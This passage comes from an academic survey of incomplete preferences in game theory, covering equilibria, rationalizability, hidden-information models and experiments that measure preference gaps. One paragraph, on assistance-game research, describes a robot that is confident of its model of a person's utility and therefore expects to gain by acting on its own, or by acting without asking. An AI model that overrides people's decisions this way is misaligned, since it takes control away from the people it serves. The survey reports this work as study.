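Suppose the opponent moves first and has three options: give the player A+, let the player choose between A++ and A, or let the player choose between B+ and B. The player can guarantee rank 1 but no better, because the opponent can impose A+. Planning to take A++ over A and B over B+ achieves this. The opponent can also guarantee rank 1 but no better, and one way to do so is to offer the choice between B+ and B. If both use these strategies, the player ends up with B but would rather have taken B+, so the strategies do not form an equilibrium even though each gives the best possible guarantee.

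### Games that never end

Backward induction cannot start if there is no last move. Such a game may also have no equilibrium, even if preferences are acyclic. Suppose an applicant can accept a job on any day, the bonus grows by $1,000 a day, and waiting forever brings nothing. Whatever day the applicant chooses, they would do better by waiting another day.

*Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2013) proves that a Nash equilibrium exists if no player has an endless chain of better and better outcomes like this one. The result assumes that there are countably many outcomes and that the set of plays leading to each outcome is a Borel set, a very broad class. The proof again first completes the preferences, using layers like the ranks above and a fixed order to break ties. It then uses Donald Martin's theorem that if the set of winning plays is Borel in a two-player game where one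 side wins and the other loses, one of the players has a winning strategy.

Bruyère and Raskin use the same repair for games in which players move around a finite graph forever. They describe preferences with automata, simple machines that read two infinite plays and determine whether a player prefers one to the other. If each player sorts the plays into finitely many classes of equally good plays, a Nash equilibrium exists in which every player needs only finite memory. They first prove this for total preferences, then extend it to preferences with gaps by ranking the incomparable classes without merging or splitting any. They leave subgame perfect equilibrium for future work.

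Infinite games may have no subgame perfect equilibrium even when preferences are total. *Infinite subgame perfect equilibrium in the Hausdorff difference hierarchy* (Le Roux, 2015) gives an example in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The outcome is y if the first player stops, z if the second player stops, and x if nobody ever stops. The first player's ranking is x ≻ y ≻ z and the second player's is y ≻ z ≻ x.

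- Suppose that the first player plans to stop at infinitely many turns. The second player then always continues, because y is better than z. But if the second player always continues, the first player can get x by never stopping.
- Suppose instead that the first player never plans to stop after some turn. The second player must then stop at some later turn to avoid x. But the first player would rather stop just before that and get y instead of z.

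The game does have Nash equilibria, including one in which the first player stops immediately because the second player threatens to stop at every turn. Le Roux proves that a subgame perfect equilibrium can fail to exist only when the players' rankings follow this pattern, provided that preferences are total and without ties, there are finitely many outcomes, and the set of plays leading to each outcome is simple enough.

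A gap in the first player's preferences can remove the obstacle. If the first player cannot compare z with x or y, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the first player always continues and the second always stops. The first player could get y instead of z, but does not prefer y to z.

In this version we can still complete the preferences without losing the equilibrium, by placing z above y. But Le Roux also constructs preferences with gaps for which every completion contains the harmful pattern, although every game in the same class has a subgame perfect equilibrium. To see how this can happen, take two copies of the stopping game, with outcomes x, y, z and x′, y′, z′, and let the second player choose at the start which one to play. The players have these preferences, and cannot compare any outcome in one of their lists with an outcome in the other:

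- First player: x ≻ y ≻ z′ and x′ ≻ y′ ≻ z.
- Second player: y ≻ z ≻ x and y′ ≻ z′ ≻ x′.

With these preference gaps, one subgame perfect equilibrium is for the first player always to continue and the second always to stop in both copies. The second player may start with either copy, because z and z′ are incomparable.

Completing the first player's preferences means ranking y against z. If y is ranked above z, the first copy has no subgame perfect equilibrium. Otherwise z is at least as good as y, so y′ ≻ z ≽ y ≻ z′. Then y′ is above z′, and the second copy has no subgame perfect equilibrium. Either way, the whole game has none. In finite games, completing the preferences first always finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, but in this infinite game it finds none, even though one exists under the original preferences.

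## How can players predict one another when preferences have gaps?

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a maximal reply to what the others do, so the players must predict one another's strategies correctly. Kokkala and colleagues doubt that they will when preferences have gaps. A player whose equilibrium strategy is incomparable to another reply has no clear incentive to choose it over that reply, so the others have no clear reason to expect it. Kokkala and colleagues therefore propose using rationalizability, which does not require players to predict each other correctly.

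### Is a gap worse than a tie?

The difficulty arises in the earlier game where Row's payoff is a vector and Column's is a single number.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (3, 0); 1 | (1, 1); 0 |
| B | (0, 2); 0 | (2, 2); 1 |

TL is an equilibrium, but Row cannot compare (3, 0) with (0, 2) and might just as well play B. If Column thinks Row is likely enough to play B, Column should play R.

A similar objection applies to ordinary mixed equilibria. In rock, paper, scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3. Every option is equally good against such an opponent, so a player has no reason to use those probabilities instead of always playing rock. Someone who accepts mixed equilibria anyway might accept TL too.

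But small changes in payoffs affect ties and gaps differently. An indifferent player will stay put if switching would leave them even slightly worse off. Row might still switch, because a gap can remain after a small change. If switching to B lowered both components of Row's payoff by 0.1, Row would compare (3, 0) with (−0.1, 1.9) and still have no preference. The gap also makes the equilibrium harder to upset. Adding 0.1 to both components for playing B would lead an indifferent player to switch, but it would give Row no reason to leave TL.

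In 1973, Harsanyi defended mixed equilibria by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways only that player sees. Each player then nearly always strictly prefers one strategy, but their choices look random to the others, with roughly the equilibrium probabilities. Slight variations would not close the gap in Row's preferences, so this defence does not explain why Row would stay at TL.

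The objection also applies to more equilibria when preferences have gaps. With total preferences, it applies to a pure equilibrium only if a player's payoffs happen to tie. The objection is weaker when something else keeps the player from switching, as when an organization continues with its current plan because its factions cannot agree on a change.

### Beliefs as sets of strategies

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced rationalizability in 1984, for players with total preferences. Bernheim noted that rational players who know the game and know that the others are rational may not play an equilibrium unless something, such as a conversation beforehand, leads them to expect the same one. Without such a shared expectation, we can say only that each player chooses a best reply to some belief about the others that treats them as rational too.

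In the original theory, a belief assigns probabilities to the other players' strategies. Kokkala and colleagues argue that a player could hardly form such probabilities without also having probabilities for the opponents' complete preferences, which would make the game Bayesian. But a player seems able to form beliefs about strategies without assuming that opponents have complete preferences. A law firm, for example, may know that three in ten applicants choose the orchestra without supposing that each applicant has a ranking.

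They instead describe player i's belief as a set Bᵢ, which contains every combination of the others' strategies that i considers possible. A strategy s is dominated given Bᵢ if there is another strategy t such that

(t, r) ≻ᵢ (s, r) for every r in Bᵢ.

A rational player never chooses a dominated strategy. Strategy t does not dominate strategy s if the two are tied or incomparable for even one combination of the other players' strategies that the player considers possible. The more combinations the player considers possible, the fewer strategies are dominated.

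Suppose it is common knowledge that all players are rational in this sense and know the game. Row then expects Column to choose only strategies that are undominated given some belief Column could hold about Row. That belief must in turn treat Row as rational, and so on without end. A strategy is rationalizable if it is undominated given some belief that meets all these conditions.

We can check this without following the endless chain of beliefs. Take a set of strategies for each player, and call these sets mutually undominated if every strategy in them is undominated when its player expects the others to choose from their sets. The rationalizable strategies are the largest mutually undominated sets, for three reasons:

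1. Every strategy in mutually undominated sets is rationalizable. Each player can believe that the others will choose from their sets, that the others believe the same about everyone else, and so on.
2. Combining several families of mutually undominated sets gives another such family, because adding possibilities to a belief never makes a strategy dominated. There is therefore a largest family.
3. The rationalizable strategies are themselves mutually undominated. Each is undominated given a belief that contains only rationalizable strategies, and it remains so if we enlarge the belief to include all of them.

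In a finite game, we can find the rationalizable strategies by repeatedly deleting every strategy that is dominated given those that remain, until no dominated strategies are left. Each player keeps at least one strategy, for the same reason that a finite menu always has a maximal option.

This can fail in infinite games. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Each player prefers winning to tying and tying to losing, would rather lose with a larger number than a smaller one, and has no preference between two wins. Naming 1 dominates naming 0. Once 0 is eliminated, naming 2 dominates naming 1. Continuing this way eliminates every number, so none is rationalizable.

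### What happens when we learn more about the players?

In the game with T and B, every strategy is rationalizable. Row prefers B to T if Column plays R but can't compare them if Column plays L, so neither dominates the other. Column prefers L if Row plays T and R if Row plays B. All four cells are therefore possible, including TR, where Row plays T wrongly expecting L and Column plays R wrongly expecting B.

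Suppose it becomes common knowledge that Row ranks payoffs by a weighted sum and that the weight w on the first component is below 0.4. For every such w, Row does better with B than with T whether Column plays L or R, so B dominates T. Column then expects Row to play B and responds with R, so BR is the only remaining outcome.

If w is above 0.4, all four cells are still possible, even if Column knows the exact weight. Row then prefers T against L and B against R, so Row's choice depends on what Column does.

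Gerasimou's partial dominance would give BR without any information about w. Row can discard T because B is never worse than T and is better against R. Gerasimou calls this a "reason-based" rule that a boundedly rational player might use. It excludes more strategies because it gives the gap against L no weight, as if it were a tie.

Adding strict preferences to a game while keeping all the old ones never makes a new strategy rationalizable. Any strategy that is undominated in the new game was also undominated in the old one, which had fewer preferences that could rule it out. The strategies that are rationalizable in the new game were therefore mutually undominated in the old one, so they were rationalizable there too. A theorist can thus start with only the preferences that seem certain without wrongly excluding any strategy.

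Kokkala and colleagues apply this to a version of Bade's duopoly, in which two firms want both profit and sales. The price is 2 minus total output, each unit costs 1 to make, and extra sales count only if the firm makes no loss. Every output from 0 to 1 is rationalizable. A firm that produces s may think its rival could produce 1 − s, which would make the price equal to the unit cost. Producing less would then reduce the firm's sales, and producing more would cause a loss. Both firms might therefore produce 1 unit, each hoping the other will produce nothing. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because the price would be 0 and each firm would lose 1.

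Now suppose everyone knows that, for each firm, a unit of profit is worth at least α units of sales. If α is 1 or less, this changes nothing. If α is above 1, the rationalizable outputs run from 1/3 − 1/(3α) to 1/3 + 2/(3α).

| α | Rationalizable outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

As α increases, the range shrinks towards 1/3, the equilibrium output when both firms want only profit. With three or more firms, any output from 0 to 1/2 is rationalizable even if the firms want only profit, so filling the gaps does not always give a precise prediction.

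### A strategy that no completion allows

Bade's theorem about completions has no counterpart for rationalizability. Every strategy that is rationalizable in a completion is also rationalizable in the original game, but a strategy can be rationalizable in the original game and not in any completion.

Kokkala and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here in terms of jobs. The law jobs A, A+ and A++ have increasingly large bonuses, as do the orchestra jobs B, B+ and B++. The applicant ranks the jobs within each career by pay but cannot compare jobs in different careers. The other player has no preferences, so both columns are possible.

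| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A+ | A++ |
| Middle | B++ | B+ |
| Bottom | A | B |

Top is better than Bottom in the left column, and Middle is better than Bottom in the right column, but each is incomparable to Bottom in the other column. Nothing dominates Bottom, so it is rationalizable.

Yet every completion excludes Bottom. If the completion ranks A at least as high as B++, A++ and A+ are above all the orchestra jobs, and Top is better than Bottom in both columns. Otherwise it ranks B++ above A, and Middle is better than Bottom in both columns. The applicant can justify Bottom only because they cannot say whether Top or Middle is better.

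Whether to allow Bottom therefore depends on what the gap represents. If the applicant cannot compare the careers, Kokkala and colleagues' definition allows Bottom. If the applicant has a ranking but an outside analyst doesn't know it, they suggest instead requiring that a strategy be undominated under at least one completion, which rules Bottom out.

An applicant who can randomise and assigns a probability to each column also has a good reason to reject Bottom. Let q be the probability of the left column. Bottom gives A with probability q and B otherwise. If the applicant instead plays Top with probability q and Middle otherwise, each career is as likely as under Bottom, but the job always comes with a bonus. An applicant who knows only that both columns are possible cannot use this argument, because the probabilities to use for Top and Middle depend on q.

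### Can we treat a gap as hidden information?

De Magistris (2022), in *Essays in economic theory*, notes that an incomplete ranking can also describe what the players know about someone whose preferences are total. In an auction, for example, everyone knows that a bidder would rather win at a low price than at a high one, but only the bidder knows how winning at a given price compares with not winning. In Harsanyi's Bayesian games, each possible version of a player is called a type, so we could give each type a different total ranking that agrees with the known part of the player's preferences.

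A Bayesian player knows their own type and so has a full ranking, even if nobody else knows it, whereas a player with a gap has no full ranking, and reflection or questioning may not produce one. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from a single choice, because an option is maximal for a player with gaps exactly when some way of completing their preferences ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu.

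The Bayesian model can still make more precise predictions. Suppose Row has a definite weight w on the first component, and Column thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If Column plays L, Row plays T when w is above 0.4 and B when it is below. Column therefore expects T with probability 0.6 and prefers to play L, so these strategies form an equilibrium. Row strictly prefers its strategy unless w is exactly 0.4, so the stability objection does not apply.

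If Row has a gap instead, it is an equilibrium for Column to play L and Row to play T with any probability from 1/2 to 1. Row's preferences give no reason to predict 0.6 over any other probability in that range. If we raise Row's payoff at TL from (3, 0) to (3.5, 0), the Bayesian model's predicted probability of T rises from 0.6 to about 0.64, while the model with a gap allows the same range as before.

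The models also differ in what Column can learn from Row's choice. If Row has a fixed weight and knowingly chooses (3, 0) over (0, 2), the weight must be at least 0.4, so Row will also choose (2, 0) over (0, 1). If Row chose without being able to compare (3, 0) with (0, 2), Column can't infer this.

These differences depend on how much the Bayesian model assumes about beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2017) study a version in which each player knows their own payoffs and considers every combination of the others' types possible, but the model doesn't assume how likely the types are. De Magistris (2024), in *Incomplete preferences or incomplete information?*, proves that the actions rationalizable for at least one type in this model are the same as those rationalizable when players' preferences have gaps. Unlike Kokkala and colleagues, De Magistris assumes that players assign probabilities to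 one another's actions.

The proof works by turning a belief about actions into a belief about types. Suppose an action is rationalizable with gaps, so that it is a maximal reply to some belief about the opponent's rationalizable actions. Given that belief, the action is best for some type of the player. Each of the opponent's actions is likewise best for some type of the opponent, and pairing every action with such a type gives a belief that a Bayesian player could hold. Conversely, any action that is best for a type is maximal for the player with gaps, because the type has all of that player's strict preferences.

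The equivalence can fail if players cannot randomise. An applicant with a gap could choose the music theory teaching job mentioned earlier, but no type would, because no weighted sum ranks that job first. If the applicant can toss a coin to choose between the law firm and the orchestra, both models rule out teaching.

The types must also remain hidden. In an example from De Magistris, Ann has total preferences, while Bob's preferences have a gap that any weight from 0 to 1 on the first of two utility functions could fill. Bob's left column is a best reply only if the weight is at least 4/7, and his right column only if it is at most 1/2. Ann's bottom row is a best reply only if she thinks Bob will play the right column with probability at least 1/2. If Ann is wrong about Bob's weight, she may play the bottom row while he plays the left column. This could not happen if Bob's weight were common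 knowledge.

A model with hidden information can also describe situations that an incomplete ranking cannot. Suppose everyone knows that a player ranks three options either as a, b, c or as c, b, a. Either way, the player would never choose b when all three are available. But the two rankings agree on no pair, so an incomplete ranking that keeps only what they share leaves all three options incomparable and allows the player to choose b. Incomplete rankings also cannot describe private information that affects someone else's payoff, such as a seller's knowledge of faults in a used car.

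An observer who assumes that a player has a total ranking may mistake a gap for irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study this problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, using assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's choices. The person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose between incomparable options, combines them with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. The person's choices therefore sometimes reverse, and a robot that assumes a single utility function treats the reversals as random mistakes. If the robot is also certain what that function is, it expects to do better by acting on its own than by letting the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person can report that options are incomparable,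 and the robot compares payoffs in the same way, deferring to a rational person is never dominated. But when the robot's proposal is incomparable to the status quo, acting without asking is not dominated either, so the robot may defer but does not have to.

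## Do people have total preferences?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated it as a question of fact whether people can always compare two options, that is, say that they prefer one or find them equally good. In experiments with simple gambles over money, people can compare nearly every pair, but about four in ten report at least one pair they can't compare. Such pairs are much more common when the options are hard to evaluate.

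### How can an experiment reveal a gap?

Ordinary experiments make subjects choose, which hides any gaps in their preferences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) points out that gaps can still show up as cycles in a person's choices. Mistakes and changes of mind also produce cycles, so experimenters look for other signs of gaps.

The simplest method is to let subjects answer "I don't know". But it is hard to give them a reason to answer carefully, since they lose nothing by guessing.

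Experimenters can use a costly delay to try to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options. An indifferent person would not pay to postpone a choice, because either option would do. In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let subjects defer choices between a lottery and various sums of money. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues later compared subjects who could defer with subjects who had to choose, and found that the forced choices were less consistent. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill review both experiments in *Difficult Decisions* (2025) and object that people may also defer because they like to keep their options open or expect to learn more about what they want.

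In Bewley's original model, an agent who cannot compare a new option with the status quo keeps the status quo. An experimenter could test for this by making each of two jobs the default in turn and seeing whether the subject always keeps the default, even when the other job comes with a bonus. That pattern would suggest that the subject cannot compare the jobs, but it could also come from laziness.

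Experimenters can also test sweetenings by finding the highest sum of money that a subject would give up for a lottery and the lowest sum that the subject would accept instead of it. Raising the offer within the range between those two sums is a sweetening that fails, as with the coffee drinker's gambles.

Finally, a subject may prefer to let a coin decide. Nobody with a strict preference for one option should want this, but an indifferent person might. Someone with total preferences who dislikes unknown probabilities might also use the coin to hedge. An experiment on randomization therefore has to rule out both explanations.

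### Telling indecision from indifference

Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok gave a general criterion in 2006 for telling indifference from a gap, and Karni and Vierø use an equivalent one in *Comparative Incompleteness* (2020). When an agent prefers neither x nor y to the other, the agent is indifferent between them if it prefers exactly the same options to x as to y. Otherwise the agent has a gap.

To apply this to choices, we look for a third option that makes the agent stop choosing one of the two but not the other. For the applicant, adding A+ to the menu rules out the law job A but not the orchestra job B. The sweetening test requires the third option to be an improved version of A or B, but here a post as a judge would also work, if the applicant preferred it to the law firm but could not compare it with the orchestra.

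The result depends on which options the experimenter can offer. If A and B are the only jobs in the world, there is no third job to compare them with, so the applicant counts as indifferent. Someone who cannot compare any two of the three jobs also counts as indifferent.

The criterion is easier to use if subjects can name every option they would be happy with. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 subjects could do this for 50 menus of gift cards. One randomly drawn menu determined the reward. Subjects who had picked everything on it received a random item, and those who had picked only some items lost money if they then wanted a different one.

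Total preferences fitted 100 of the 138 subjects (72%), and 83% of those had at least one tie. But the fit is approximate, since Gerasimou allowed up to 15 of a subject's 50 choices to be errors. Simulated subjects who chose at random needed at least 25 errors to fit. Gerasimou was looking for ties rather than gaps, and the other 38 subjects may have had gaps in their preferences or just been careless.

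### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Each subject compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

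To encourage careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each subject's preferences from their answers. They then paid some subjects according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a new question. The estimate left out every "don't know", so guessing instead could only make it less accurate.

Subjects said "don't know" in 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other. These answers came from 39% of the subjects, who gave them in about 7% of their comparisons. The most any subject gave was 17 out of 50.

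In a further test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs behind symbols, written here as x and y. They also described some payoffs with needlessly complicated arithmetic.

| Comparison | Prefers one | Ranks them the same | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
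| First complicated pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second complicated pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

People said "don't know" when the missing information mattered, not just because a payoff was hidden, and 76% of them said it at least once.

In the main experiment, subjects also answered "the same" mostly when the gambles were similar and "don't know" mostly when they were dissimilar. We would expect this if people find it easy to trade a dollar in one case for a dollar in the other, but hard to weigh a safe gamble against a very uneven one.

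Another check resembles a sweetening test. If a subject cannot compare a gamble with the reference, they should not prefer the reference to a version of that gamble that pays more in both cases. When subjects strictly preferred one of these two options, it was the improved gamble 87% of the time. The figure for ties was almost the same (89%), so this check shows that the answers were orderly but does not separate gaps from ties. It also leaves out the cases a sweetening test needs, in which the subject still has no preference after the improvement.

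#### Beliefs or tastes?

A subject might be unable to compare two gambles because they don't know how likely an outcome is or how much risk they are willing to take. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 43% of subjects who were unsure of the probability reported a gap in their preferences, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When they told about 300 new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people's attitudes to risk.

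#### What happens when the same people have to choose?

The same subjects also answered every question without the "same" and "don't know" options. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often. The "same" and "don't know" answers they had given explained about a third of the violations.

Subjects also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free not to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of. If so, 98% of subjects had a gap of one kind or the other. This figure is much weaker evidence than the 39%, because each subject stated about 45 strict preferences, and someone with total preferences who slipped at random on one question in twenty would have a 90% chance of reversing at least one. Better evidence is that subjects reversed their preferences most often on the questions where others said "don't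 know", although people may also make more mistakes on hard questions.

### Gaps that total preferences cannot explain

Halevy and colleagues look for choices that nobody with total preferences would make, given some weak further assumptions, rather than asking subjects whether they have a preference. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. Everyone wants to win the prize, so any gap in their preferences must come from beliefs about the shapes, not from tastes.

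Each round had three questions. In two of them, the subject compared a bet on one of the shapes with lotteries with known chances of winning. The subject could name a single chance of winning at which to switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range within which a coin flip would decide between them. In the third question, the subject chose between the two bets and could again randomize.

Suppose a subject names the range from 45% to 55% for both bets. Preferences that are both total and convex cannot explain this. Preferences are convex if, whenever two options are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of the two is also at least as good as the third.

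1. Offered a 55% chance of winning instead of the bet on the left shape, the subject lets a coin decide. If preferences are total, the coin toss must be at least as good as the 55% chance, because the subject could have taken that instead.
2. The same is true of the bet on the right shape.
3. By convexity, an equal mixture of the two coin tosses is also at least as good as the 55% chance.
4. That mixture gives the subject the 55% chance half the time, and each of the two bets a quarter of the time. One of the bets must win, so the overall chance of winning is 52.5%.

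The subject would therefore find a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance. If the subject has a gap in their preferences, the first step of this argument fails, because their coin toss shows only that they do not prefer the 55% chance to the alternative.

In 53% of rounds, subjects behaved as if they had a definite probability in mind. They named at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those (about a sixth of all rounds) their answers did not fit any total and convex preferences. Most subjects (73%) gave such answers at least once, but only 19% did so in five or more rounds.

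One pair of rounds distinguishes gaps from ties especially well. In one round subjects saw two squares, and in the other they saw two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. To compare the rectangles, they had to weigh height against width.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Named at least one range | 32% | 54% |
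| Did not fit total, convex preferences | 19% | 28% |

Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape in both rounds. But they tended to treat the squares as a tie and often could not settle on a value for the rectangles.

Bewley's model fits many of these answers. If the probability that the left shape is larger lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the probability for the right shape lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the four numbers average 0.5. In 51% of the rounds with a range, the average of the four numbers in the answers was between 0.49 and 0.51. Halevy and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's model.

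Their main result still depends on convexity and a weak form of transitivity, so someone who wants to keep totality could reject one of those instead. But rejecting convexity would remove the usual explanation of why a person with total preferences would want to randomize at all.

In an earlier pair of experiments, participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of the participants did not fit models that combine total preferences with certainty independence, the assumption that mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes how a person ranks them. According to Halevy and colleagues, the second experiment tried to separate gaps in preferences from hedging. A person who randomizes to hedge gains from it and should be willing to pay for it, so Cettolin and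 Riedl took an unwillingness to pay anything as a sign of a gap. They conclude that about half of their subjects behaved in line with a version of Bewley's model, and that mistakes do not explain the pattern.

### Gaps and cycles in the same data

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, with different prices for the accounts each time. Only one account would pay out. The second account had a one-in-three chance of being the one that did, and subjects did not know how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two.

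Dembo and colleagues look for pairs of choices that contradict each other. Suppose a subject chose x when y would have cost less than the whole budget. The subject could have spent the full budget on y+, which pays more than y whichever account pays out. If the subject later chose y when x was affordable, they took x over y+ and then y over x. Indifference cannot explain these choices, just as it cannot explain the applicant taking B over A+ and later A over B.

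Only 20 subjects (13%) made no contradictory pair of choices, and none of those 20 had longer cycles. Another 25 (16%) had some longer cycles that contained no contradictory pair. Dembo and colleagues attribute the contradictory pairs to incompleteness and these longer cycles to intransitivity.

The contradictions were small. For the median subject, shrinking each budget by 3.6% would have removed them all. The results were similar in an experiment where 168 subjects knew all the probabilities. This similarity agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that unknown probabilities explain few of the gaps.

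This is weaker evidence of gaps than a "don't know", because subjects had to choose something every time. Someone with total preferences who was slightly careless with the mouse would also contradict themselves at little cost. As with any sweetening, we could also keep totality by giving up transitivity.

A more direct test would check whether some incomplete preference explains all of a person's choices. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, develop tools for this test and apply them to three existing experiments. Ribeiro notes in announcing the paper that the test becomes computationally hard if the researcher cannot choose the menus. For data from outside the laboratory, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option a lower and an upper utility instead of a single number. They show how a researcher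 who sees only how many people chose each option could reject the hypothesis that everyone has total preferences, and they apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio.

### Why do the estimates differ?

The estimates differ partly because experimenters count different things. Nielsen and Rigotti found gaps in 39% of people's preferences, but in only 2 to 3% of comparisons. The share of people with a gap also rises with the number of questions, since each question is another chance to find one.

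The questions also differ in difficulty. Nielsen and Rigotti fixed their gambles in advance, and many were easy to rank. Halevy and colleagues asked each subject to find the point where a bet and a lottery are most evenly matched, which is where we would expect a gap in preferences, if there is one.

Most of these experiments offer only money. For *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with one that had perfect health and perfect social relations but a lower income. Each answer determined the income in the next question, for up to ten rounds, and the questions ended if the respondent said "don't know", which 26% did. People in worse health said it more often, perhaps because perfect health was further from their experience.

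This is lower than Nielsen and Rigotti's 39%, even though health and income seem harder to compare than two sums of money. However, the Dutch respondents answered at most ten questions instead of 50, and they may also have guessed. Someone who answers all ten questions has typically said, to within about €2 a month, how much income in perfect health would be as good as their present life. It's hard to believe that three-quarters of people know this. But respondents who found the questions unclear said "don't know" more often, so some of those answers may reflect confusion rather than a gap in their preferences.

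The Dutch choices were hypothetical, so subjects had no financial incentive to answer truthfully. Halevy and colleagues object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment rule does not guarantee honest answers, and that subjects who wanted to randomize had no way to indicate this to the algorithm. Halevy and colleagues' own payments give subjects a reason to answer truthfully, but the researchers have to use extra assumptions to infer gaps in subjects' preferences from the answers.

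### Measuring the size of a gap

Karni and Vierø propose measures that depend less on how many questions the experimenter asks. Each is the width of a range in which the person has no preference:

- **Beliefs:** the range of known chances of winning a prize that the person cannot rank against a bet on some event for the same prize.
- **Tastes:** the range of certain sums that the person cannot rank against a lottery with known probabilities.
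- **Overall:** the range of certain sums that the person cannot rank against a bet on the event.

Suppose a person thinks the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and isn't sure whether to value money in proportion to its amount or to the square root of its amount. The belief measure is 0.2. An even chance of $100 is worth $50 on the first valuation and $25 on the second, so the taste measure for that lottery is $25. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth at most $60, using a probability of 0.6 and the first valuation, and at least $16, using a probability of 0.4 and the second. The overall measure is therefore $44.

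Karni and Vierø consider a person who has a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions, and who prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every combination of the two. They prove that the belief measure for such a person does not depend on the size of the prize, so experimenters could compare beliefs across studies with different stakes. The other two measures do depend on the stakes, because larger stakes bring more risk.

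These measures would show whether the gaps found in 39% of people are wide or barely noticeable, which the percentage alone does not. Some of the experiments already come close to using them. Halevy and colleagues' subjects named ranges that were about 27 percentage points wide on average. Karni and Vierø also describe payment schemes that reward people for reporting their ranges truthfully, and use a simple investment problem to show that an investor with wider gaps is harder to predict and slower to respond when prices change.

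### Is there evidence from games?

None of these experiments involves a game, because the subjects' rewards depend on a word, a shape, a draw or an estimate of their own preferences, and not on what another person chooses. The experiments therefore do not show how often players have gaps in their preferences, whether they expect gaps in others' preferences, or what they do about these gaps.

We can roughly estimate how often gaps would matter. Finding the pure equilibria of a game with two players and two strategies each takes four comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 3% chance of being a gap, the chance of at least one gap would be about 11%. With three strategies each, there are 18 comparisons and the chance is about 42%. Real gaps cluster in particular people and comparisons, so most pairs of players would probably have fewer gaps than this estimate implies. But games are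 more complicated than gambles on a single word, and the complicated gambles produced far more gaps.

Gaps in preferences would also be harder to detect in a game. Halevy and colleagues' subjects had no opponent to outguess when they randomized between the two bets. A player in a game may randomize because they are indifferent, cannot compare the options, or want to stay unpredictable.

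## Does rationality require total preferences?

Totality could be a standard for rational people even though many people's preferences have gaps, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic cast no doubt on arithmetic. But in the 1962 paper that introduced his one-way utility, Aumann called totality "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought that, like other axioms, it described people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a norm.

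Aumann argued that some of the choices the axiom covers are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and may feel unable to decide about them honestly. Others are too complex for intuition, and a person might prefer to make no decision at all. People may also be willing to state only rough preferences. Someone might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery when the chances are reversed, but not want to say exactly at what chances the preference changes. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

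The point about hypothetical choices applies to much of game theory, since players never get to choose between most pairs of outcomes. But it does not excuse every gap in a person's preferences, because some of these choices are real. An applicant with offers from a law firm and an orchestra faces one, and so does the patient in an example from Karni and Vierø. One treatment is expected to give the patient 20 more years at 70% quality of life, and another 15 more years at 90%. A doctor could multiply years by quality and get 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, but the patient may be unsure whether this is the right way to trade length of life against quality, and the calculation does not help with that.

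Bales and colleagues also argue that people cannot have total preferences, and that rationality cannot require the impossible. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, but people can do only finitely many computations in a lifetime. This argument proves less than it seems to, because a simple rule can settle infinitely many comparisons. For example, someone who wants only money can rank any two sums. Such a rule is harder to find when outcomes differ in several ways.

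According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements a person has but does not require a judgement about everything. On this view, someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has made a mistake, but someone with no view about how x and y compare has not, unless there is a reason to form one.

### The small-improvement argument

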